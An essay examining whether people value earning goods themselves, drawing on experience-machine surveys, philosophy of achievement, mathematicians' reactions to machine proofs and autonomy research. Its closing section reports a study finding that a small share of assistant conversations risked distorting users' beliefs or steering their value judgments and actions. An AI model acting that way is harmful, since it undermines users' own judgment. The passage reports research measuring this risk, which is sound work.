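In the 2018 survey, 32 per cent still refused once friends and family had gone into machines, so at most about a third of that group valued reality and their own decisions together more than the pleasure and health on offer. Weijers also looked for traits that predicted who would refuse in the first group. People who called themselves competent in the activities important to them were, if anything, more likely to accept the machine, the opposite of what one might expect if people refused in order to keep using their skills. But the result was not statistically significant, and Weijers warns that he had not corrected for the number of traits he tested.

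### Real decisions in a simulated world

A change of wording between two of Weijers's studies comes closer to separating decisions from reality. In 2011, Weijers gave first-year philosophy and business students an earlier version of the Boris story, which said that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions and faced tough situations". The 2012 version said instead that it only "felt like you made autonomous decisions", and that "you didn't really do these things".

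Both versions simulate the results, but people make real decisions only in the 2011 version. If people care about deciding for themselves even in a simulated world, fewer should choose the machine in the 2012 version. In the scenario where Boris had already spent half his life in the machine, 75 of 124 students (about 60 per cent) chose it in 2011, compared with 54.5 per cent in 2012.

That is a fall of 6 percentage points, but with groups this small the true change could be anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 8. A study would need more than 1,000 people in each group to detect a 6-point difference reliably. The groups were also made up of different students, surveyed in different years and not all studying the same subjects. The new wording made a second change by having people face tough situations only "occasionally", which might make the machine more attractive.

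Students could also easily have answered without thinking about the line about decisions. It appears in the middle of a long story, in a description of the reader's own earlier visit to the machine, and the reader has to infer what Boris would be doing for the rest of his life.

The 2011 study also included a version in which Boris was offered a place in a machine. Only 45 of 93 students, about 48 per cent, said he should accept. Changing the status quo shifted the answers by 12 points among that year's students, twice the shift between years when the wording about decisions changed. Even the 12-point difference was only borderline statistically significant. The comparison between years gives no clear sign that real decisions matter to people, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

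### Paying for something real

These answers are all about imaginary lives, and nobody gained or lost anything by giving them. Economists usually prefer to watch people make choices that require giving something up, but they can't easily do so here. If you choose the real version of something, you know that you have it, so your choice can't show whether you would still want the real version if you could never tell that it was real.

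Arrieta and Bolte (2023), in *Red or Blue Pill?*, registered an experiment that gets around this by having people choose for someone else. A participant called Alex will receive two economics books containing either original handwritten notes to him from the authors or fake notes that nobody could tell apart from the originals. Other participants, who know that Alex prefers the originals, decide how much of a surprise cash bonus he should lose to get them, up to $50. They decide once for the case where Alex will learn which notes he has, and once for the case where he won't.

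The plan was to recruit 1,500 people and compare their choices for others with their answers to a question about Nozick's machine. *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, by Arrieta Zefferino, reports results from this method. In it, 42 per cent of participants treated a person's welfare as independent of what the person believes, 22 per cent treated it as depending only on beliefs, and 29 per cent cared about both beliefs and reality. So about 71 per cent gave some weight to what was actually true, even when choosing for somebody else.

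This is better evidence than a questionnaire that people value reality, and it also shows why valuing reality is different from valuing earning. Whichever set of notes Alex receives is a gift he did nothing to earn. If people will give up some of his money to get him the genuine ones, they think it matters that a gift is real. An AI that supplied real medicine and real houses would completely satisfy that preference.

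### Asking about the result machine

A survey could test earning more directly than the experience machine does by comparing two lives in which the result is real. Suppose Boris can write a novel over the next five years, or an AI can give him the same novel tomorrow. He would know where it came from and be equally happy either way. If he took the AI's novel, he would spend the five years on other things he enjoys. If most people said he should write it himself, that would suggest an earning premium, the extra value a person puts on a good because their own effort or decision produced it.

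The researcher could measure the premium by improving the AI's novel until people changed their answer. Telling half the respondents that Boris has always written his own books, and the other half that an AI has always supplied them, would show how much of the preference came from the status quo. The researcher could then repeat the question, replacing the novel with a cure for Boris's daughter's illness, since people who want Boris to write his own book may not want him to spend five years looking for a cure he could have tomorrow.

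The experience machine surveys don't measure how much people value earning. Someone who put no value on earning, but wanted a real world with real people in it, would refuse Nozick's machine, choose the real life for Boris when both lives were equally happy, and pay for Alex's genuine notes. That person could still accept all the help a trustworthy AI offered.

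## Whether effort gives goods their value

Surveys can show what people want, but not whether they have good reason to want it. Some philosophers argue that people have good reason to want to earn things, because difficulty makes an activity better for the person doing it. If these philosophers are right, people who thought about it long enough might come to agree and want an AI to leave them some difficult things to do.

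### Unnecessary obstacles

People who play games accept difficulty they could easily avoid. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that you could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the quickest way of reaching that goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. Players accept the rules because without them there would be no game. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing, since he would rather have the machine.

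Suits argued that playing games would be everyone's main pursuit, and the highest good, in a world that supplied everything else. One of his characters could order a house telepathically but builds it by carpentry, because that takes more skill.

In the first half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Thomas Hurka defends a weaker claim, that playing games is one good among others. He argues that good games are difficult and that difficult activities are good in themselves, so playing good games is good in itself. The first premise is easy to accept. Rock, paper, scissors, for example, is not difficult, and it is not a good game. To support the second, Hurka points out that tying a shoelace is not usually an achievement, that building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale, and that difficulty mostly explains these differences. He also thinks life in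 the experience machine is poor partly because nobody inside it ever reaches a real goal.

Hurka illustrates the idea with a scoring system. Each goal a person reaches other than by luck scores 1, plus 1 for every goal they reached as a means to it. Suppose Amina puts on a village festival by arranging music and food, each of which takes two smaller jobs. The four small jobs score 1 each, the music and the food 3 each, and the festival 7. The total is 17, compared with 7 for seven unconnected small jobs.

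The same scoring applies to help from an AI. If an AI does Amina's four small jobs and only her own work counts, the music and food score 1 each and the festival scores 3, so her total falls to 5. But if the time she saves lets her organize a festival for the whole district, with seven goals of her own arranged in the same way, her total returns to 17. On this model, help need not reduce the value of what people do, as long as they have something larger to attempt.

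Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) and her related papers give the fullest account of why difficulty should be good. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) explains that, on her account, an achievement requires a difficult process that leads to a product, and the person must bring the product about competently. Winning the lottery is extremely unlikely, but it isn't an achievement because it takes no skill.

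Bradford defines a difficult activity as one that takes effort. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) admits it is strange that difficulty should make anything valuable, since people generally avoid it. She answers that it is good to use the capacities characteristic of human beings, including the will. Difficult things exercise the will, so doing them competently is good. In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) adds that the value of the product, even a cure for cancer, can't fully account for the value of the achievement.

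The weak point is the link between the will and effort. A poet might write her best short poems in a few minutes, without struggle. These look like achievements, but she has hardly used her will. In *Not Always Worth the Effort*, Hirji (2019) argues that Bradford's view gets some central cases wrong because it considers only the will, and that an achievement can exercise other human capacities instead. If so, people could want to use their abilities without caring whether doing so is hard.

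*The Competition Account of Achievement‐Value* still ties an achievement's value to difficulty, but measures difficulty by how hard other people would have to work to compete with you. This fits the case of the poet, since most people could not match her poems however hard they tried. But if AIs count as competitors, the account has the odd implication that an AI able to write equally good poems instantly would make hers less of an achievement, even if she never used it and nobody read its poems. Chess players avoid this problem by comparing themselves with other people, though computers have beaten the best players for decades.

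### Harder surgery

Suppose a surgeon can take out an appendix with both hands or with one behind her back. The one-handed operation would be a greater achievement, but patients would refuse it and her colleagues would report her. If difficulty is good in itself, it is hard to see why it should count for so little here.

The obvious reply is that difficulty is good but the patient's life matters far more. Suppose operating one-handed adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a patient who would otherwise live another 50 years. The expected loss is a thousandth of 50 years, or about 18 days of life. To justify the risk, the surgeon's achievement would have to be worth more than that, and the patient would bear all of it and get none of the credit.

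The objection is harder to answer without the extra risk. Even if both operations were equally safe and quick, few people would think the surgeon had a reason to choose the harder one. Bradford and Hurka could answer that choosing a difficult job is different from making a job more difficult. A medical student may reasonably choose brain surgery over an easier specialty because it is hard, and still want every operation to go as smoothly as possible. Deliberately making an operation harder would use the patient to give the surgeon a challenge.

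Hurka thinks difficulty is worth most when the result matters and there is no easy way to get it. Of two equally difficult activities, he says, the one with a worthwhile result is better in itself as well as more useful, so Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than Tiger Woods. But once an easy way exists, people have reason to refuse it only if they care more about the activity than the result, or if they can have the result anyway.

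Hurka accepts that something is lost when effort is no longer needed. If pushing a button cured every disease, people could still go through all the procedures of medicine as a game, but they would not be curing anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill. Nick Bostrom explores this loss at length in *Deep Utopia* (2024). Hurka compares it with the philosopher G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain. Compassion may be a great good, but nobody would prolong a child's toothache for the sake of sympathy. Hurka concludes that a world without need could still be better overall, because it would keep the value of difficult games.

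### What is worth leaving undone

Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in *High Challenge*, a 2008 essay. He imagines software that helps people through the hard parts of computer games. If players want only gold and points, the designers might as well make the games easier, until the player just looks at a screen announcing victory. Nobody would want to play that, so the goal can't be all that players care about. He concludes that a good long-term future needs goals worth pursuing as well as reaching, and that the challenge and effort have to be real.

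The argument works for games, but Yudkowsky doesn't extend it to everything. He says that if you had spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien superintelligence offered you one for thirty dollars, you should take it, because one patient's suffering outweighs any fun you might have had in solving the problem. If cancer counts as an emergency, this fits his guess that people would want only emergency aid from an AI. But it leaves little room for withholding medicine so that people can discover it themselves.

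The philosopher Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) gives a different reason to want something left to do. Wolf holds that a life has meaning when a person loves things worth loving and actively engages with them. An argument for less help would add that an AI could supply every worthwhile result, leaving people with nothing worthwhile to engage in and so no meaning in their lives.

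That extra premise is doubtful. A father who reads to his daughter is doing something worthwhile even if a machine reads better, and so is a woman who sings in a choir, whether or not they find it difficult. Wolf's view supports less help only for people whose main project the AI could complete, such as a scientist who has built her life around malaria research.

That researcher might not find a game much of a replacement for her work. Wolf discusses Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever. In a version by the philosopher Richard Taylor, the gods take pity on him and make him love rolling stones. Wolf thinks this Sisyphus would be content but his life would still lack meaning, because nothing worthwhile comes of it. Hurka thinks a difficult activity can have value even if its goal is trivial. So the end of malaria could be a greater loss to the researcher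 on Wolf's view than on Hurka's. But her project is worthwhile because people are dying of malaria, which is also the reason not to delay a cure for her sake.

### Things that nobody earned

Michael Sandel's *The Case against Perfection* (2007) argues against using genetic engineering to improve children and athletes. Sandel, a political philosopher, thinks people should be open to what comes "unbidden", a word he takes from the theologian William F. May. He argues that good parents love their child as a gift and not as something they designed, and that designing children would weaken this attitude. He concludes that parents should not try to choose their children's talents.

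If Sandel is right, some things are better because nobody worked for them. He also doubts that effort explains what people admire in sport, because a mediocre basketball player who trained harder than Michael Jordan would not deserve more acclaim than Jordan. People like to think success comes from effort, but they also admire natural gifts.

Sandel's view does not support full provision either. If parents asked an AI for a musical daughter and got one, they would have ordered her talent without earning it, and Sandel would object as much as if they had engineered it themselves. He gives people a reason to want less of some kinds of help, but the reason has nothing to do with earning. His argument is also open to the surgery objection, because a childhood illness is unbidden too, and he accepts that doctors should treat it.

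Ordinary life contains many other goods that people are glad not to have earned. A boy who learned that his mother loved him only because of his exam results would think he had less than he had believed. Someone with perfect pitch doesn't usually wish she had needed ten years of practice to get it. People may value a ring inherited from a grandmother more than one they saved up for. These cases refute the claim that effort always makes a good more valuable, though effort could still add value to some goods.

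### Nobody to congratulate

Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that machines are taking over the work that would count as an achievement. This leaves an "achievement gap", in which people can no longer claim credit for the result. The term mirrors the "responsibility gap", in which a self-directed machine does harm and no person seems to be to blame.

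Suppose a radiologist used to find tumors herself and now passes on what a program finds. Her patients may do better, but she has little to be proud of when the program is right. In Bradford's terms, she is still part of the process, but her part now involves far less difficulty and competence.

She may still have as much meaningful work overall. She might spend the time on patients whose symptoms nobody can explain, just as Amina went on to organize a larger festival. Also, not every achievement gap is a loss. Washing a family's clothes by hand took effort and skill, but few people with a washing machine miss that achievement. The argument supports less help only where people valued the achievement and would have nothing comparable to replace it.

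### Mathematicians and machine proofs

This happened to mathematicians on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. One result was related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who had done it would have won "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honors in mathematics, as Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. Because a model produced the result, there was nobody to give the medal to.

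Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the medal in 2022, found that the manuscripts included 16 questions he had been working on. He said he cried that night and woke his daughter, according to Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’*. Vanguard's *AI challenges Mathematics by solving the unsolvable* (2026) reports that he told colleagues all his avenues of research were gone. If he had wanted only the answers, he should have been delighted.

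But he also said that OpenAI wanted to prove it could "massacre" mathematicians. Much of the anger was about the company's conduct, or about harm that a competent and trusted AI need not cause. The Association for Human Mathematics, which called for a boycott, said that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that publishing it was a show of power. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, said the release had wiped out the research programs of many people early in their careers. Someone may want to find a proof herself mainly because she needs a job.

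Others complained that they could not understand the results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Wiskundigen slaan alarm* (2026), Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, compared AI companies to a guest who dumps carcasses of raw meat on your table and says your food problem is solved. This complaint would not apply to an AI that presented its results in a form mathematicians could understand.

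Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a solved problem contributes fully to mathematics only after people have checked the proof, explained it clearly, absorbed it into their own work and put it in textbooks. He thinks some of this has to be hard. As a young man he struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, writing frustrated notes on them, and came to understand how Bourgain thought. He warns that an overly polished proof may be easy to read but hard to learn from.

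Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further. He calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematics and human understanding its product, and says each reader has to rebuild that understanding. This is a good reason to think that nobody can simply hand it over. But readers can do the work of learning a proof that someone else discovered. Students today understand Galois theory no worse for not having invented it. An AI that taught very well could give people a great deal of understanding, and one that could safely change their brains might not need to teach them.

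Some mathematicians seem to care about discovery itself. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to solve them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and Plus Magazine quotes him as saying it is "ok to grieve" for what will be lost. Cédric Villani, who won the medal in 2010, said that the path in mathematics matters more than the conclusion. In a statement published by the University of Edinburgh, Peter Scholze said he prefers to think about his ideas without AI, and compared them to children who must grow over the years.

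More than 1,000 members of the Association for Human Mathematics have promised to do research entirely without AI. This resembles a game in Suits's sense, since they accept an avoidable obstacle to keep an activity they value. But unlike chess players, who can start a new game whenever they like, mathematicians can't be the first to solve a problem that a machine has already solved. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that AI companies are using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource.

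Other mathematicians welcome machine proofs. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) asks whether it would be "all that bad" if AI helped settle problems such as Goldbach's conjecture. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) calls it misguided to think of mathematicians as competing with AI, just as drivers aren't competing with their cars to see who is faster. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), written after the October release, Klainerman says that if AI can find proofs that have defeated people, "so much the better". He sees the discovery of concepts as the creative core of mathematics. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher, but Galois transformed algebra by explaining why.

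Most of these optimists expect people to keep the part of mathematics they value most. Klainerman doubts that AI will invent new concepts. Yu Deng, another of the 2026 medalists, expects mathematicians to supply theories and ideas while AI works out technical details, and says that the joy of studying mathematics won't change. He was one of more than 20 mathematicians interviewed over the summer for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, many of whom were hopeful about their own work. They are in the same position as Amina when the AI has taken over the small jobs but she still has a larger festival to organize. Tsimerman thinks AI will take over the theories as well. If he is right, we can't infer from what Deng and Klainerman say about proofs whether they would also welcome being given the theories.

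Some of those interviewed argued that even an AI better at every mathematical task would not remove people's reasons for doing mathematics. This suggests that they value the activity enough to continue when nobody needs their results, but it doesn't show that they would want the AI to withhold its results from everyone else.

Nobody has surveyed mathematicians on whether they would accept clear, correct proofs from an AI they trusted, and people who are upset are more likely to make the news. The reactions still make it plausible that some people would give up something they value to find things themselves. But these people have organized their lives around finding proofs. An engineer who uses a theorem probably never had any prospect of proving it, so she is given the result either way, whether by Duminil-Copin or by a machine.

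### Goods that contain effort

These arguments are most convincing for goods that include a person's own action, such as having climbed a mountain. A helicopter can take you to the summit, but you won't have climbed there. No other person or AI, however powerful, can give you that good, because you have to do the climbing yourself.

| Goal | What an AI could give you | What it could not give you |
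|---|---|---|
| Standing on a summit | The view from the top | Having climbed there |
| Settling a conjecture | The proof and a clear explanation | Having found the proof |
| Having a home | The house | Having built it |
| Recovering from an illness | Your health | Having discovered the cure |

For the goods in the last column, the worry is that help might take away the chance to get them. You can still climb a mountain after a helicopter has landed on it, and you can build a second house. But once an AI has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it, so someone who cares about being first has a reason to want an AI to leave some problems unsolved, even if it would explain the answers perfectly.

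The table does not show how much anyone wants what is in the last column. For the climber, it may be almost the whole point. A patient with pneumonia probably has no wish to discover antibiotics, and a family without a home may badly want a house but care very little whether they built it. Most of what people have, including their medicines, their roads and nearly everything they know, already comes from someone else's work. An AI that supplied such things would usually replace that other person's effort rather than the recipient's.

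## What studies of autonomy say about being helped

Even if effort adds nothing to the value of a good, having everything done for you might still be bad for you. Psychologists have studied what happens to people when someone else takes over their tasks and decisions. Many of them use Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory. In this theory, everyone needs autonomy (acting willingly and in line with one's own values), competence (being effective at what one does) and relatedness (being close to other people).

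### Needs and preferences

Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, define a need as something people must have to grow and stay well psychologically, as plants need water. They claim that neglecting any of the three needs they identify (autonomy, competence and relatedness) seriously harms people, even those who don't value it. They contrast these needs with motives such as the desire for power, which plenty of healthy people never satisfy.

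A need in this sense is different from a preference. If the theory is right, a man who sees no point in being good at anything will still suffer if he lacks competence. Once he learned this, he might want an AI to leave him some things to master, but only for the sake of his well-being. He would therefore have no reason to refuse a helper who could give him the same well-being in some other way.

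Researchers mostly measure the needs with questionnaires. People rate how free they feel to do things in their own way, how capable they feel and how close they are to others, and researchers compare these ratings with mood, health or persistence. Much of the evidence is therefore correlational, and a cheerful person may rate everything highly. It also means the theory concerns how competent people feel. Nozick's machine could make someone feel like a superb surgeon, and if she filled in a questionnaire inside the tank, her answers would indicate that her need for competence was satisfied.

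### Relying on someone willingly

Deci and Ryan (2008), in *Facilitating Optimal Motivation and Psychological Well-Being Across Life's Domains*, argue that people can accept help and still be autonomous. They take independence to mean managing alone, which people may do unwillingly, for instance because they think they ought to look mature. People can also depend on others willingly, because they find it comforting and enjoy the relationship.

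To find out how willingly someone does something, researchers ask about their reasons. The reasons range from outside pressure, through guilt, to seeing the activity as important and simply enjoying it. A common way of scoring the answers is

*score = 2 × enjoyment + importance − guilt − 2 × pressure*

Psychologists usually ask about people's reasons for doing activities such as schoolwork, but the same questions work for accepting help. Suppose Olga and her neighbor both let their sons do all their shopping, and each parent rates four reasons for accepting the help on a scale from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (very true).

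| Reason for letting him do it | Weight | Olga | Her neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys his visits | +2 | 3 | 1 |
| It leaves her time for things she cares about | +1 | 4 | 2 |
| She would feel guilty if she refused | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| He would be angry if she refused | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Score | | 6 | −6 |

Because the formula doesn't include the amount of shopping, Olga can count as depending on her son autonomously while her neighbor, who gets exactly the same help, doesn't.

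The need for autonomy is therefore a much stronger reason against imposing help than against giving a lot of it. An AI that forced a single unwanted vaccine on a woman would take away more of her autonomy than one that ran her whole household at her request. Withholding help can also be an imposition. If an AI refused to treat a man's bad back so that he could have the satisfaction of recovering by himself, it would push him into an independence he never chose.

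Experiments on rewards support this distinction between the size of a gift and the pressure that comes with it. In 1999, Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner combined the results of more than 100 experiments on whether rewards change people's interest in things they already enjoy. Tangible rewards such as money generally reduced that interest, but rewards that didn't depend on doing the activity or reaching some standard tended not to affect it. Deci and Ryan's explanation is that people don't feel controlled by such rewards. The lump-sum AI's million dollars is a reward of this kind, but the rewards in the experiments were much smaller, and none was large enough to let someone stop working.

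### Competence when everything is available

Competence is harder to combine with abundant help. Olga can gladly let her son do her shopping, and she may feel closer to him for it, but she won't feel any better at shopping. If an AI did everything for her as well as he does the shopping, she might have very little left to be good at.

Deci and Ryan describe people who are interested in an activity as working to master challenges that suit their abilities. They give the example of a man who sits down at a keyboard in the evening and loses himself in a piece of music. He wouldn't enjoy it if someone forced him to play, or if he felt unable to master the piece. Nobody needs him to play it, and a recording would sound better. He satisfies his need for competence without having to be useful, so he could still satisfy it by playing even if an AI could play anything.

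He might not keep playing. People can lack any intention to act, which Deci and Ryan call amotivation, when they don't believe that a result depends reliably on what they do. A person who knew about the top-up AI would see it in much this way, so the theory supports Yudkowsky's worry that people who count on help will stop trying. It gives less reason to worry about help that leaves results depending on what people do.

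People who lose the chance to be competent may not ask for it back, which is one way they can misjudge what is good for them. Deci and Ryan argue that people who can't satisfy a psychological need often adapt, find substitutes and make fewer direct attempts to satisfy it, whereas people who go without food think about food more and more. If so, an AI that relied on people to complain when life had become too easy might not hear any complaints for a long time.

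### Plants and visitors

The best-known experiments on making people's decisions for them took place in nursing homes. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that residents were frail partly because they had almost no decisions to make. They tested this in a Connecticut home and published the results in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976).

At a meeting on the fourth floor of a nursing home, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, and they got choices to make and a plant to look after. At a meeting on the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and nurses watered their plants. The World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives average happiness ratings from a week before the meetings and three weeks after. The average rose from 6.31 to 6.65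 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. Langer and Rodin also reported that the fourth-floor residents became more alert and active.

These ratings cover only 45 of the 91 residents. Residents on the fourth floor were already happier by 0.32 points before the experiment began, a difference nearly as large as their later gain. The researchers also assigned treatments at random by floor rather than by person, so in one sense they had a sample of two. Hall points out in *Hotels and houseplants* that one floor might have had kinder staff or more sunshine.

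Rodin and Langer went back after 18 months and found that nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents as doing better. By then, 7 of the 47 residents with responsibility for a plant had died (15 per cent), against 13 of the 44 others (30 per cent) (Green, 2014). The 1977 paper reported a *z* score of 3.14 for this difference, which would make it very unlikely to be chance. A published correction then reduced the score to 1.73 and called the result "only marginally significant".

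Green recalculates the probability of such a difference arising by chance as about 8 per cent, above the usual cutoff of 5. With so few people, the numbers are compatible with anything from a death rate 32 percentage points lower among the plant-keepers to one about 2 points higher, so Hall goes too far in concluding that responsibility for a plant had no true effect on mortality. Even if the true rates were 15 and 30 per cent, a study would need about 120 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

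Later experiments were no larger. World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* describes one in Ohio that divided 40 residents among three groups and gave some of them a bird feeder to look after. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared two groups of 14 residents. A comparison that small can reliably detect only a very large effect, about the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than 84 per cent of people.

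Another experiment suggests that giving people control temporarily may be risky. In 1976, Richard Schulz divided 40 retirement home residents into four groups. One group decided when students visited and for how long, one only knew the times in advance, one had visitors at random, and one had none. Residents who controlled the visits did better than those with random visitors or none, but no better than those who only knew the times. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents over the next few years and reported in 1978 that those who had benefited declined sharply after the visits stopped, while the others stayed about the same.

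The residents had lost their visitors as well as their control, so their decline doesn't show what losing control alone would do. But people with random visits also lost their visitors and didn't decline in the same way. Each group started with about ten people, so a few illnesses could have produced the whole pattern. The finding is still a reason for an AI to be careful about giving people control over something and later taking it back.

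All these residents had unusually little to decide, so a small choice may matter more to them than to someone who makes choices all day. The Connecticut residents also earned very little of what they received. Both floors were given their plants, and staff still provided the fourth floor's meals and medicine. If the results hold up, they support giving people something of their own to look after alongside generous help. But the results may not be about control. The psychologist James Coyne thinks changes in health-related behavior could explain why residents with plants or pets do better, according to the McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*

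### Help that teaches and help that nobody notices

If abundant help threatens competence, the form of the help should matter a good deal. The Israeli psychologist Arie Nadler distinguishes autonomy-oriented help, which gives people the means to solve a problem themselves, from dependency-oriented help, which gives them the full solution. A neighbor gives the first kind by showing you how to bleed a radiator, and the second by coming round every winter to do it for you.

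In 2006, Nadler and Samer Halabi published four studies of when people accept help from a group with higher status than their own. People resisted help most when the difference in status seemed open to change. In the last study, which involved competing high schools, students who identified strongly with the lower-status school were especially reluctant to accept dependency-oriented help. They seem to have been protecting their standing against a rival. A person may want to do the same with a wealthy cousin or an AI company, without objecting to the solution being offered. So the studies are better evidence that people dislike looking inferior than that they want to earn things.

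The results do fit the trials by Liu and colleagues, in which most of the harm appeared among people who used an AI for answers rather than hints. Competence is a reason to want hints with something one hopes to be good at, but not with a problem one just needs fixed, such as a burst pipe.

In a study published in 2000, Niall Bolger and colleagues followed couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar exam, and both partners kept daily diaries. Those taking the exam coped best when they didn't notice the support their partners reported giving. When they did notice support, they tended to feel more depressed. But partners may have offered more obvious support on the worst days, which would produce the same pattern even if the support did no harm.

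Bolger and David Amarel later tested this in experiments with women who expected to give a speech. Support that was plainly directed at the speaker either failed to calm her or made her feel worse. The same kind of support worked better when it was indirect, for instance when another participant asked the experimenter a question whose answer the speaker could use. Bolger and Amarel argued that people can take obvious help as a sign that they aren't coping.

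This counts against the idea that people need less help. If the harm comes from feeling incapable, an AI could do just as much and be more tactful about it. But an idealized preference is one a person would still hold with full information, including who did the work. A woman who prided herself on a speech might feel cheated to learn that an AI had quietly fixed it. She could avoid the deception by agreeing in advance that the AI may help without telling her each time.

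### When someone else chooses

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper raised a stronger doubt about whether people need to make their own choices. In a study published in 1999, they asked Anglo American and Asian American children aged seven to nine to solve anagrams. Some children chose which set of puzzles to do, an experimenter chose for others, and a third group heard that their mothers had chosen. The Anglo American children solved the most anagrams when they had chosen for themselves. The Asian American children solved the most when they believed their mothers had chosen, and they spent more of their free time on the puzzles afterwards.

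If this is right, some people do better when someone they trust decides for them. A capable AI that everyone trusted might be in the mother's position, and its choices might then motivate people more than their own would.

Defenders of self-determination theory reply that a child who gladly does what her mother picked is still acting autonomously, because autonomy means willingness. They also argue that willingness matters in every culture. *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003) surveyed 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States and found that autonomy was associated with well-being across the four cultures. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) studied 264 high school students in Russia and the United States. The Russians saw their parents and teachers as more controlling, but in both countries students who felt adults supported their autonomy were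 more motivated at school.

This reply makes the theory untestable if psychologists call a mother's choice autonomous whenever it works. To test it, they need to measure willingness separately from success, which Iyengar and Lepper didn't do. Shui-fong Lam and Xue-hua Bao came closer in studies published in 2008. They found that Hong Kong children who felt close to their mothers or teachers were about equally motivated whoever made the choice, while children who felt less close did better when they chose for themselves. Feeling autonomous went with motivation in both cases.

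Both sides can therefore agree that people sometimes thrive on decisions they didn't make, though they disagree about what to call this. For a trusted AI, the name matters less than the finding that closeness to the person choosing makes so much difference. Nobody knows whether people would come to feel about an AI as these children felt about their mothers. The tasks were also small, and a girl who is happy for her mother to choose her anagrams may not want her to make larger decisions, such as whom she marries.

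### People who already work with AI

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Reports*, studied how help from AI affects motivation. They ran four online experiments with 3,562 people on tasks such as writing and brainstorming. People who worked with generative AI produced better work. When they then did a different task alone, the improvement disappeared. They felt more in control, but they were also less interested and more bored.

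The drop in interest may only reflect the contrast between working with help and working without it, even though it looks like evidence that help weakens the wish to do things. Someone who has to wash dishes by hand after a week with a dishwasher will probably find it tedious and may want the dishwasher back. The increase in control comes closer to supporting the claim about earned goods, but these people also enjoyed themselves less, so having control over a task was evidently not enough to make it worth doing.

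What a person does while the AI is helping seems to matter more than how much the AI does. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that people who play a passive part in the early, creative stage of a task can be less satisfied and produce worse work, and that stronger writers may lose most. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* describes research in which employees found work more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results. According to the literature review *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, workers who can decide how to use AI may rearrange their jobs to make room for more inventive work, while those whose employers build it into rigid procedures may just comply.

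AI can also increase motivation. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which university students became more motivated with AI-assisted teaching, perhaps because quick, personal feedback made the work feel manageable. Some of the added motivation may fade as the novelty wears off. Teaching is also probably the kind of help that harms competence least, because its purpose is to make the student more capable.

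But people can hand over their judgment without noticing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. An AI model classified the conversations, and in a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of its answers came within one step on a four-step scale.

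Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those on software. In one pattern, people asked for romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, received them with instructions about how many hours to wait before replying, and seemed to send the messages word for word.

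Sharma and colleagues did not count relying on an AI assistant as a problem in itself. They point out that adults sometimes give up authority willingly, and that someone who uses GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill without losing power over their life. This agrees with Deci and Ryan's view of autonomy, though someone who enjoyed navigating might miss the feeling of competence.

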